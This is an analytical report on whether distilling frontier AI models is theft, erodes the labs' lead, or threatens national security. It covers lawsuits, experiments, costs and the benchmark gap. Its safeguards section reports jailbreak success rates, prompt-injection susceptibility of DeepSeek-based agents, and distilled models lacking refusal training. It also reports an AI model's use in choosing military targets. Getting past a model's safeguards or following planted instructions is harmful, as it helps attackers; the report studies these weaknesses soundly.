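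Suing xAI would also carry risks. xAI could demand OpenAI's internal records to find out whether OpenAI had distilled other companies' models. A court might also rule that the Copyright Act pre-empts OpenAI's training ban, and OpenAI could then no longer use the ban to threaten anyone else. Or OpenAI may think the damages would be too small to justify another case against Musk. It still has time to sue, since California allows four years for claims over a written contract.

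A decision by OpenAI not to sue xAI would do little to weaken a contract claim against DeepSeek. A company can choose which breaches to pursue, and one customer cannot excuse its own breach by pointing to another's. Trade secret claims are a partial exception because the owner has to take reasonable measures to protect the secret. If OpenAI knew that xAI was training on its outputs and did nothing, DeepSeek's lawyers could argue that OpenAI had not treated those outputs as secret. One tolerated case probably wouldn't defeat the claim, especially as OpenAI bans the practice and tries to detect it. A long record of ignoring American distillers would damage the claim more.

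### The labs' own training data

OpenAI and Anthropic built their models partly from books, articles and websites whose owners never agreed to it, so critics find it hard to sympathise when the labs complain that someone has trained on their work without permission. After Anthropic accused the Chinese labs in February, commenters quickly brought up its own record, including a $1.5 billion settlement with authors. According to Lichtenberg, the settlement paid about $3,000 per book for roughly 500,000 books. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* that the court approved the settlement in July 2026.

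That case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, produced one of the first rulings on whether a lab may train a chatbot on copyrighted books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use, but that downloading pirated copies to keep in a permanent library was not. Days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for the lab in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but warned that training without permission would often be illegal because a model could flood the market with works that compete with the originals.

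Both judges relied partly on the lack of evidence that the models gave users substantial copies of the books. Later research has weakened that point. Beck Reed Riden describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full text. The models then reproduced up to 85–90% of some books that were not in the fine-tuning data, which suggests they had stored the text during their original training.

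*Ross* is the main ruling the other way, and lawyers disagree about how widely it applies. Madigan (2026), writing for a group that represents copyright owners, gives its view in his title, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use. The Third Circuit stressed that Ross's search engine was not generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, adds that Ross competed more directly with the owner of the material it used than OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta do in their cases.

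The labs reply that learning from published text to make something new is fair use, whereas a distiller breaks a contract, often lies to get access, and builds a direct substitute. The point about substitutes has some force, because Claude's customers might well want a cheaper Claude, while a novelist's readers don't usually want a chatbot instead of the novel. In that respect, a company that distills Claude is closer to Ross than Anthropic is.

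But the reply undermines most of the claim that distillation is theft. If a lab may learn from millions of books without taking anything from their authors, then a rival doesn't take anything from the lab merely by learning from its answers. The authors even have a stronger claim to ownership than the labs, because they hold copyright in their books and the labs probably hold none in their models' answers. The labs can still complain about the broken promise and the deception. The court in *Bartz* made the same distinction, and Anthropic won on the training itself but ended up paying because of how it had obtained the books.

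AI labs have themselves been accused of taking data improperly. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025, alleging that the company had scraped users' posts in breach of Reddit's terms. If Reddit is right, Anthropic did to Reddit much the same thing that OpenAI's lawyers suggested xAI had done to OpenAI. In November 2026 two publishers and a group of authors sued the companies behind xAI's Grok, alleging that they had pirated books to train it, according to Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books*.

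## Whether distillation erodes the frontier labs' lead

When OpenAI complained that DeepSeek was free-riding, its point didn't depend on a theft. A competitor could train on a lab's answers without breaking any law and still make it less profitable to build the next model. The argument has four premises:

1. A frontier lab's lead comes from expensive research and computing.
2. Distillation passes much of what that spending produced to a competitor, at a small fraction of the cost.
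3. The competitor can then catch up sooner or charge less, so the lab earns less from its investment.
4. Lower returns lead labs and their investors to spend less on future models.

The first premise is fairly well supported. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a paper from Italy's central bank, cites estimates that the computing used to train GPT-4 cost $79 million and that Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra cost $192 million. Those estimates exclude experiments, which use most of a lab's computing, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Epoch also found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (the company behind Z.AI) combined.

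The second premise needs testing, because the teacher's lab loses little if a student model learns only a little of what its teacher can do.

### What a student learns from its teacher

An early experiment suggested that distillation copies a model's style much better than its knowledge. In 2023, many people expected cheap imitations of ChatGPT to match it soon. To test this, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, fine-tuned open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Human raters judged about 70% of the imitations' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the imitations did no better than the models they started from. They had learned ChatGPT's confident tone and use of lists, and the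 raters often missed their mistakes.

The 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 on a set of factual questions before this training and 15 afterwards, compared with ChatGPT's 31. When the researchers trained it instead on about 6,000 ChatGPT examples of the same kind of question, it scored 27. Distillation had closed most of the gap with ChatGPT on this narrow task but had not reduced it in general. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a company with a much stronger underlying model could keep its advantage, while one that relied on special fine-tuning data was easier to imitate.

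That study is a poor guide to what distillation can do today, because its base models were weak and the ChatGPT of the time produced no long reasoning traces. In January 2025 DeepSeek showed how much smaller models can learn from such traces by fine-tuning several on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that, according to DeepSeek, these models beat the small models it had tried to train directly by reinforcement learning (trial and error). Epoch AI collected the scores below, which cover competition mathematics (AIME and MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

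| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model DeepSeek distilled from R1 kept 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% on the harder AIME, so a single test can make a copy look much closer to the original than it is. DeepSeek also had R1's complete reasoning traces, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic hide their models' complete traces from customers.

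In *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on just 1,000 problems with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini. Its score on the AIME math exam rose from about 27% to 50%. A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics, so the model must already have learned most of what it needed, and the traces taught it to work through a problem at length.

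A model can also learn to reason without a teacher model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made from V3's base model by reinforcement learning alone, rewarding it mainly for correct answers. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, almost as high as the finished R1's. V3's training data may have included text from other models, so R1-Zero doesn't prove that DeepSeek gained nothing from OpenAI's models, but the rise in its score came from training without a teacher.

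*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning usually beat distillation on the same mathematics problems, and that distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat either method alone. This suggests that a competitor that distills gets a head start but still has to do the reinforcement learning itself.

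*The Distillation Game* (2026) reports a direct test with recent American models. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, on traces from versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. Its score on school-level word problems rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%, whereas training on questions and final answers alone raised it only to 3%. Part of the larger gain may have come from learning how to present an answer, since a score near zero suggests that the original model often failed to present one properly. On harder problems, the model scored between 12% and 16% after training on the traces, not far above the 11% it reached with final answers alone.

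Larger student models come closer to their teachers' performance. In *Solving Without Stopping* (2026), students of 4 billion, 1.7 billion and 0.6 billion parameters reached 92%, 74% and 55% of their teacher's score across three mathematics tests. But a larger student also starts out more capable, and may gain less from distillation. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) measured the improvement from matching a teacher's probabilities. On olympiad mathematics, a 0.6-billion-parameter student gained 4.3 points, a 4-billion one gained nothing and an 8-billion one lost a point. The 4-billion model still failed more than half the problems, so it had room to improve. A student's score as a share of its teacher's can therefore overstate how much it gained from distillation. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) recommends always checking that distillation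 has improved on the student's original score.

Skills seem easier to distill than facts. In on-policy distillation, the student makes its own attempts and the teacher corrects them. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) states its conclusion in its title. The researchers checked it on real material with two teachers made from the same starting model, one trained on 809 questions about facts from 2026 and the other on competition mathematics. The difference probably arises because a teacher can correct a bad step in the student's reasoning, but a student that has never seen a fact will rarely produce it for the teacher to approve. A developer can still teach facts by training the student on the teacher's answers, but those answers must contain the facts.

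Long tasks, such as writing and testing a whole program, are another difficulty. A student trained on its teacher's successful work sees few of the situations that its own mistakes will lead to. If it departs from the teacher's course with probability ε at each step, and the steps are independent, Taboga gives the chance of at least one departure in *T* steps as

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^T$$

If a model has a 1% chance at each step of departing from the behavior it imitates, the chance of at least one departure is about 10% over ten steps, 63% over a hundred and more than 99% over five hundred. A departure doesn't always make the model fail, but a model trained only by imitation may not be able to recover. Reinforcement learning gives it practice on its own mistakes.

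On-policy distillation gives the student similar practice, since the teacher responds to what the student did. *ActionOPD* (2026) applied it to small Qwen models that carry out tasks with software tools. The models' general ability improved modestly. Their average score on four tests outside their training rose by 3.3 to 6.9 percentage points, and the stronger teacher produced the better students.

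On a single narrow task, a student model can nearly replace its teachers. *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the combined scores of five proprietary models to predict which sentences hold readers' attention. It kept 90% of the five models' joint advantage over a simple baseline and matched the best single model. A customer who needs only that task no longer has to pay for the expensive models.

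The second premise is therefore true of particular skills but mostly false of a frontier model as a whole. The main weakness of this evidence is that the student models in the 2026 experiments had at most 14 billion parameters, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Nobody outside the Chinese labs has seen a comparison of a model that size trained with and without the outputs of American models.

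### What 16 million exchanges amount to

In its first report, Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude by three Chinese labs, about 150,000 of them by DeepSeek. If the average exchange was 2,000 tokens long, the three labs collected 32 billion tokens in total, of which DeepSeek collected about 0.3 billion. The table compares these amounts with the sizes of some training datasets.

| Text | Tokens |
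|---|---|
| DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude | 0.3 billion |
| Examples used to train R1's students | about 4 billion |
| Fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open American model | 20 billion |
| All three labs' exchanges with Claude | 32 billion |
| Pre-training text for DeepSeek-V3 | 14,800 billion |

The figure for R1's students is Epoch AI's, at 5,000 tokens per example; the Epoch estimate that CNAS used for R1's fine-tuning was higher, at 6.4 billion. The Olmo figure comes from Nathan Lambert, who worked on that model, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

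All 32 billion tokens together are only about 0.2% of what DeepSeek used to pre-train V3, but they are a lot for fine-tuning, eight times the size of the dataset used to train the models distilled from R1. DeepSeek's own share of the tokens is less than a tenth the size of that dataset. Lambert assumed much longer exchanges, of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which would make both the total and DeepSeek's share 5 to 12.5 times larger.

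The cost depends on how the tokens divide between prompts and answers, because answers are dearer. Say each exchange has 500 tokens of prompt and 1,500 of answer. At the prices Taboga lists for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, $3 per million tokens of prompt and $15 per million of answer, 16 million exchanges cost

$$8{,}000 \times \$3 + 24{,}000 \times \$15 = \$384{,}000$$

At Claude Opus 4.8's higher prices of $5 and $25, they cost $640,000. DeepSeek's share is $3,600 to $6,000. Even with Lambert's longest exchanges and the higher prices, the total is only about $8 million, and SecureWorld notes that transfer stations sell access at a fraction of the official price.

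If each exchange used 2,000 tokens, the exchanges would have cost the three labs less than 1% of the estimated cost of the computing used to train GPT-4. This is weaker support for the free-riding argument than it appears, because OpenAI's spending produced a complete model, while the exchanges are useful only to a company that has already paid to pre-train its own. That company must then also pay for filtering, further training and failed experiments.

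The example also helps in assessing the American agencies' complaint that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 omits the cost of distilled data. If the agencies meant what DeepSeek paid for the data, its known Claude exchanges would add only a few thousand dollars, though its use of other models may have cost much more. If they meant what American labs had spent developing the abilities behind those answers, the omitted sum could be enormous, but it doesn't belong in an account of DeepSeek's spending because DeepSeek didn't pay it.

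How much a lab gains from these exchanges depends on their content as well as their number. Muennighoff and colleagues got a large improvement from 1,000 well-chosen examples, while a million near-identical requests may teach a model very little. When Claude scores another model's answer, the score takes only a few tokens, but it can change which answers that model learns to produce. According to Lambert, researchers have often found that a particular teacher's outputs make the student worse. He thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were a small team's experiment with a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model, but that the amount MiniMax and Moonshot collected could "meaningfully improve" the later stages of training.

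### How much the Chinese labs owe to distillation

The US advisory in September called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, and a US official told Reuters, in the report carried by AsiaOne, that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

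The White House's April memorandum, NSTM-4, is in some tension with the advisory. Michael Kratsios wrote in it that distilled models appear to match American ones on selected benchmarks, which implies that they fall short elsewhere. Axios quotes his warning that companies building on "such fragile foundations" should have little confidence in the result. He was predicting what would happen as detection improved, and gave no test results. But if distilled models only seem to match the American ones, the American labs have kept more of their lead than the benchmarks suggest. The damage would then come from customers who choose by benchmark and don't notice the difference.

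People who train models for a living mostly side with the Chinese insiders. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, draws on experience at Zyphra, an AI company that itself distills other companies' models. According to Beren, distilled examples give a model some initial ability to solve a kind of problem, and reinforcement learning on its own attempts then produces the big improvements. American labs pay human experts to write out solutions as starting examples. If Chinese labs lost access to American models, they could hire experts too, or let their models learn from their own successful attempts, as R1-Zero did.

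Beren argues convincingly that Chinese labs could continue without distilling, but the argument also partly supports the charge of free-riding. If hiring experts is slow and expensive and distilling is cheap, a lab that distills saves money that its American rivals had to spend. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* similarly predicts that a cut-off would be a temporary setback. It would hurt independent labs most, because large technology companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have plenty of their own data.

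Lambert's view has stayed much the same. He argued in *How distillation is used today*, written after the release of Kimi K3 in July, that labs mainly use rival models' answers in the early stages of fine-tuning, with about a million prompts, and that much work remains after that. Distillation helps most when a lab enters a field where it is weak, such as research-level physics. He thinks distillation is becoming less important overall because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance.

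He also thinks that distillation from Claude Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3, because the two models were released so close together. The agencies could still be right that Moonshot distilled Fable 5 for K3, since Moonshot may have gained little from the answers it collected. Records of Moonshot's queries can't show how much its model improved.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a lab approach broad frontier ability with several times less computing, but probably not ten times less, which is roughly how far behind the poorer labs are in computing. The evidence is indirect. In one comparison, people preferred GPT-5's answers to GPT-5-mini's only about 56% of the time, although the mini model is probably several times smaller. However, OpenAI had full access to the model it was distilling, and Epoch notes that the mini models do noticeably worse on some other tests.

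### The size of the gap

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so comparing open with closed models gives similar results to comparing Chinese with American ones. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (3 December 2026) put the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. DeepSeek had estimated in the spring that its V4 model trailed by three to six months, according to *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026).

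SCSP tracks the gap with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks into one scale. China's best model was about 26 points behind the American one in September 2023, 3 points behind in January 2025, when R1 came out, and 9 points behind in November 2025. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158. The top American score had risen about 21 points in the 17 months before Fable's release, so the 5-point gap is about four months of progress at that rate. Lambert warns that Chinese labs' approach to benchmarks makes them look a little closer to the frontier than they are.

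These dates don't fit very well with the claim that distillation was the main cause. The gap narrowed mostly before January 2025, while the agencies date the Chinese campaigns from "at least late 2024". It then widened during 2025, when the agencies say several of the companies were distilling American models. It might have widened further without distillation, and some Chinese labs may have distilled American models earlier without anyone recording it. SCSP cautions that convergence doesn't establish causation, because benchmark scores can't show how much of a lab's progress was its own and how much came from a rival.

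With a lead this short, though, even a small contribution from distillation can matter. If it saved Moonshot six weeks, that would be half of a three-month lead. But a follower that depends on its rivals' answers still has to wait for those rivals to improve. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who had trained a model on OpenAI's answers, warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

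### xAI as a test case

Most Chinese labs are short of computing power, so it is hard to tell whether they trail because distillation gives them too little or because they can't train large enough models. xAI had enough computing power to lease some to Anthropic, and it also distilled OpenAI's models and, reportedly, Claude. If distillation closed most of the gap with a frontier lab, xAI should have caught up.

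By Musk's own account, distillation had not eroded the frontier labs' lead. On 10 November 2026 he said that Grok 4.8, which xAI had not yet released, was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, International Business Times UK reported. He predicted that the next model, Grok 5, would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months. The first remark is more credible, since he had no commercial reason to criticize his own product.

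xAI's position does count against the strongest version of the second premise, that anyone with enough computers can buy a frontier model's abilities through its API. It says little about weaker versions. Nobody outside xAI knows how much it distilled, and if it used only a few thousand of OpenAI's answers, there was never much to pass on. Anthropic cut off its official access to Claude in January, long before Opus 5.5 existed. Its coding team had reportedly lost several leaders, and Epoch AI thinks that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably already inefficient for their size. Without distillation, Grok might have been further behind still.

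Comparing xAI with Moonshot doesn't help much in judging whether distillation erodes the frontier labs' lead. Moonshot is a much smaller company, but its Kimi K3 ranked third on a broad index of model ability at its release in July, ahead of xAI's Grok 4.5. Moonshot may have better engineers, or it may have distilled more or more skilfully. An outsider would need to see both companies' training data to tell these explanations apart.

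Musk's admission adds to the free-riding argument because it suggests that a rival's answers are useful even to a company that has enough chips to do without them. OpenAI and Anthropic usually describe distillation as a way for Chinese companies to make up for their lack of chips. A competing chatbot also costs OpenAI the same amount whether its owner is American or Chinese.

### Returns and future investment

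The third premise is that distillation lowers the frontier labs' earnings. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (Sen, Wu and Ziani, 2026) analyses this with a simple economic model. An incumbent sells an AI model of quality *q*₁ at price *p*₁. A competitor trains on answers bought from the incumbent and sells an AI model of lower quality *q*₂ at price *p*₂. Customers differ in how much they care about quality, which the simplest version represents as a number *s* between 0 and 1. A customer gains *sq* − *p* from buying, and chooses the product with the larger gain, or neither if both gains are negative.

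In one of the paper's examples, the incumbent's model has quality 1 and costs 0.6, and the competitor's has quality 0.5 and costs 0.15. Without a competitor, the incumbent sells to the 40% of customers with *s* above 0.6. With one, customers with *s* between 0.3 and 0.9 prefer the cheaper model, and the incumbent keeps only the top 10%. If it doesn't change its price, its revenue from customers falls by three quarters. The customers' total gain rises by more than half, from 0.08 to 0.125, because many who couldn't justify the old price now buy something.

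That example shows the effect of any cheap competitor, whether or not it distills. To isolate the effect of distillation, Sen and colleagues compare a competitor that distills the incumbent's model with one that gets its training data elsewhere. The distiller's model is always at least as good as the other competitor's, and the incumbent can lose a lot if its answers are much cheaper or better than the other data. If the other data is just as cheap and good, the incumbent does slightly better against the distiller, because the distiller pays it for the answers. At the prices in the token example, though, that income would be trivial for Anthropic.

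Real customers have reasons to stay that the model leaves out. As Taboga points out, they buy reliable service, security guarantees and tools such as Claude Code along with the AI model, and a competitor can't distill any of these. Moonshot temporarily stopped taking new subscribers after releasing Kimi K3 because it couldn't serve them all. Still, a big enough saving can persuade a customer to switch. Taboga cites the start-up Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars.

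Taboga's figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models, show both effects. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the share of traffic going to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64% to 23%, but the number of tokens those models handled grew almost fortyfold because total use grew so much. OpenRouter's customers switch models more easily than most, so these figures probably overstate the American labs' loss of share. They also don't show how much of that loss was due to distillation, since some of the models that gained share might have been nearly as good without it.

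Investors don't seem to have treated Kimi K3 as a disaster for the American labs. In the days around its release, futures tied to OpenAI's value fell by 5% and those tied to Anthropic's by 1.8%, while shares in Zhipu fell by 35% and in MiniMax by 17%. Taboga doesn't attribute these falls to the release alone, because other news was moving the markets that week and the futures trade thinly on cryptocurrency exchanges. But a new model priced close to the frontier is a more obvious threat to other Chinese labs selling similar models than to the American labs.

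The fourth premise, that lower returns reduce future investment, has the least evidence. Sen and colleagues don't test it, because their model holds the incumbent's quality fixed. Spending has risen steeply since the first accusations against DeepSeek. Nvidia, which supplies most AI chips, had revenue of $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 and $82 billion in the same quarter a year later. American labs might have invested even more if nobody had distilled their models. But close rivals may also make them spend more, because a lab that stops improving will soon have nothing better to sell than its imitators do.

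Epoch AI notes that a lab worried about distillation can also keep its best models for itself or for selected customers. This protects its lead without cutting research, but the lab gives up revenue and everyone else has only weaker models to use.

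## Whether distillation is a national-security problem

A government might want to stop distillation even if it isn't theft and costs the frontier labs little. American officials and analysts give four reasons. They say that distilled capabilities reach China's military and security services, and that student models lack their teachers' safeguards. They also say that distillation offsets US controls on chips, and that Chinese labs publish their models' weights, which makes the results available to everyone. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* combines the four into one argument for sanctions. But the four reasons rest on different evidence, and the concerns about safeguards and published weights could apply to an American company too.

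### Use by China's military and police

Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, a report for CNAS, explains why military access matters. In 2026 Claude reportedly helped the US military choose targets in Iran, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets there in the first 24 hours. If a Chinese company can copy such abilities from Claude, China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), may get them even though Anthropic refuses to sell to China. Chinese companies also have little freedom to refuse the state. A 2017 law requires every organisation to support national intelligence work, and the policy of "military-civil fusion" aims to help the PLA benefit from civilian research.

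The evidence of state use is good for models from two of the accused companies. SCSP finds documented state use and research for DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, but only indirect ties for MiniMax and Moonshot. According to Just Security, the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, found dozens of PLA contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. Remler adds that the PLA is buying more systems based on DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models, and that some units have begun using them for intelligence work. Beihang University, which does research for the PLA, has filed patents on using DeepSeek to improve drone swarms' decision-making. Leaked documents from the Beijing firm GoLaxy describe a DeepSeek-powered system that builds psychological profiles and runs fake online personas. GoLaxy aimed the system at Hong Kong and Taiwan, and the company's clients included the PLA unit responsible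 for psychological warfare against Taiwan.

For MiniMax and Moonshot, the argument relies more on what Chinese law could make them do. Yet these two companies accounted for about 99% of the exchanges in Anthropic's first report, and DeepSeek for less than 1%. Only Alibaba has both a very large count of exchanges and documented state use. Direct ties matter less when a company publishes its weights, because the PLA can then download the model without the company's help, as it can with American open-weight models.

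A contract for a DeepSeek-based system doesn't show that the PLA is using anything DeepSeek learned from an American model. SCSP's diagram shows a path from an American API through a student model to a state system, but SCSP notes that the diagram doesn't trace an actual chain for every model.

The link is clearer where military researchers did the distilling themselves. The Citizen's *Chinese military researchers use US AI models to develop defence systems* gives examples from Reuters' review of military research. In one paper, researchers from PLA Unit 96941 said they couldn't use commercial AI models directly on classified information. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could work inside military networks. According to Cheung's review for Jamestown, *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (2026),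 the paper reported no significant difference in accuracy, completeness or concision between the two models' summaries. The copy had one advantage over the original for a military, because it worked without sending anything to OpenAI, so OpenAI couldn't monitor it or cut it off.

In another case, researchers at North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a text classifier they intended for monitoring social media. Cheung also describes work by Xidian University and a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, whose researchers collected eight answers to each question from OpenAI's InstructGPT and corrected the weaker ones by hand before training a model on them.

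These were narrow tasks, and the teachers were small or old models. Cheung points out that such papers appear one or two years after the work, so they show the minimum that Chinese military researchers can do now. That delay is a fair reason to expect more recent cases, but it isn't evidence of them. Some of the more alarming projects may not involve an American model. Reuters describes researchers who shrank an image-processing model to fit on drones, and others who ran target-recognition models during simulated naval operations, but it names no American teacher in either case. OpenAI and Anthropic can't prevent a military from distilling its own large model into a small one. Cheung also finds that most of the surveillance research, such as work on fitting models into street cameras, distills Chinese models.

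The main objection is that the PLA would have capable models anyway, and that better models wouldn't remove its other difficulties. Remler considers Chinese models good enough for some intelligence analysis and planning, but not ready for wider military use. Weapons have little room or power for large models, enemies jam communications, and armed forces run old software that is hard to connect to new systems. Even Cheung, who wants action against distillation, calls its role in Chinese AI "not decisive". Chinese military researchers have distilled American models, and the PLA uses models from companies accused of doing so. But there is no public evidence of a specific, important military ability that China would lack without distillation.

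### Whether students lose their teachers' safeguards

In his April memorandum, quoted by ASIS International, Michael Kratsios wrote that distillation lets foreign companies "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models". The worry is that a distilled model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon when the original model would refuse.

A distilled model can lack safeguards even if nobody deliberately removes them. American labs protect their models partly by training them to refuse dangerous requests and partly with separate filters that check prompts and answers. The filters stay on the lab's servers, so a distiller never gets them. The distilled model could learn to refuse from examples of refusals, but a developer who wants Claude's programming skill will mostly ask Claude for ordinary programs and will probably discard any refusals as useless.

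Distillation is a way to get a model's capabilities without its safeguards, but the developer can still add safeguards of its own, just as an American lab has to after pre-training a model from scratch.

Distillation might also weaken safeguards that the student model already had. Just Security refers to research suggesting that adversarial distillation can erode a model's safety training. Remler cites a related finding that fine-tuning open-weight Chinese models on harmless scientific data can bring out malicious behaviour, and notes that American open-weight models have the same weakness. To isolate the effect of distillation, researchers would have to train one copy of a model on an American model's answers and another on equally good material from elsewhere, then compare how often each refused dangerous requests. The government evaluations of Chinese models did not isolate this effect,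 because they tested finished products that differ from American ones in many other ways.

Those evaluations do show that several Chinese models have weak safeguards. DeepSeek's R1 refused harmful hacking requests less than half as often as GPT-4o or Claude Opus 4.5, according to Remler. In tests by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, AI agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker.

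The results for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, were mixed. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even when testers used a jailbreak. But when testers stated no malicious purpose, it refused none of 10 tasks that involved developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models and less often than the other Chinese ones. CAISI couldn't hijack it with any of the publicly available attacks it tried. The agencies accuse both DeepSeek and Z.ai of distilling American models, so distillation alone doesn't explain why their safeguards differ so much.

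Safeguards can also vary greatly between models from the same company. Remler reports that refusals on a set of harmful biology questions fell from 98% to 6% for Tencent's models when the company moved to reasoning models, and from 96% to 7% for ByteDance's. Refusals recovered only after public benchmarks exposed the drop, which suggests that the companies could restore the safeguards when they had a reason to. Neither company is among the six in the September advisory, although either may have distilled American models too.

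Chinese developers know how to restrict what a model says. CAISI asked models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, and measured how far their answers repeated the Communist Party's talking points. An updated version of DeepSeek's R1 scored 25.7% in Chinese, compared with 1.4% to 3.6% for models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If DeepSeek learned from American models, it did not keep their political neutrality, and it could presumably have put similar effort into training its models to refuse hacking requests.

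The most serious recent warning concerns GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, which Anthropic published on 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model could build complete exploits without human help. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic benefits if customers distrust Z.ai, a competitor. But CAISI's own assessment, published twelve days earlier, had described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

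Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks to finish security checks and strengthen the model's safeguards, and planned to limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed that no Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as a reason for such a delay before. By Anthropic's figures, this work was inadequate. That is a good reason to worry about GLM-5.3, but Z.ai could have released a model with equally poor safeguards even if it had paid experts to write every training example.

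### What distillation saves in computing

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to limit China's computing power. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025, which found that the US controlled about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14%. Chips matter for AI mainly because labs use them to build capable models, so if a Chinese lab can buy an American model's answers for a few cents each, it gets some of the benefit of American chips without importing any. Remler therefore considers distillation the most important of China's responses to the controls.

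A lab needs computing power to pre-train a model, run experiments, improve the model by reinforcement learning and serve customers. Distillation mainly reduces the computing needed to find good training examples. Without a teacher model, a lab can have its own model attempt each problem many times and keep the successful attempts, which takes a lot of computing. Distillation lets the lab buy a good answer from the teacher straight away.

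Under assumptions favourable to distillation, this particular saving is still small compared with pre-training. In the earlier cost example, the three labs in Anthropic's first report collected 24 billion tokens of answers from Claude. Suppose a lab wanted the same amount from its own model, and only one attempt in 50 was good enough to keep. It would have to generate 1.2 trillion tokens. Generating a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, and training on one takes about six. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so for a model of the same size the ratio of the two costs is

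$$\frac{2 \times 1.2}{6 \times 14.8} \approx 2.7\%$$

The true share of chip time would be higher, because chips generate text less efficiently than they train on it. If the lab's own model never solves a problem, more attempts won't produce an example to learn from. Distillation can also spare a lab some failed experiments and let a small model do the work of a larger one. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the computing needed to approach the frontier several times over, but that estimate includes more than the computing used to find examples.

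If Epoch is right, distillation considerably weakens the export controls. Remler cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that without exports of advanced chips to China, the US would have more than ten times China's computing capacity. A threefold saving in computing would reduce a tenfold disadvantage to roughly a threefold one, at least for a lab trying to match abilities that American models already have. It would help much less with abilities that no American model has yet.

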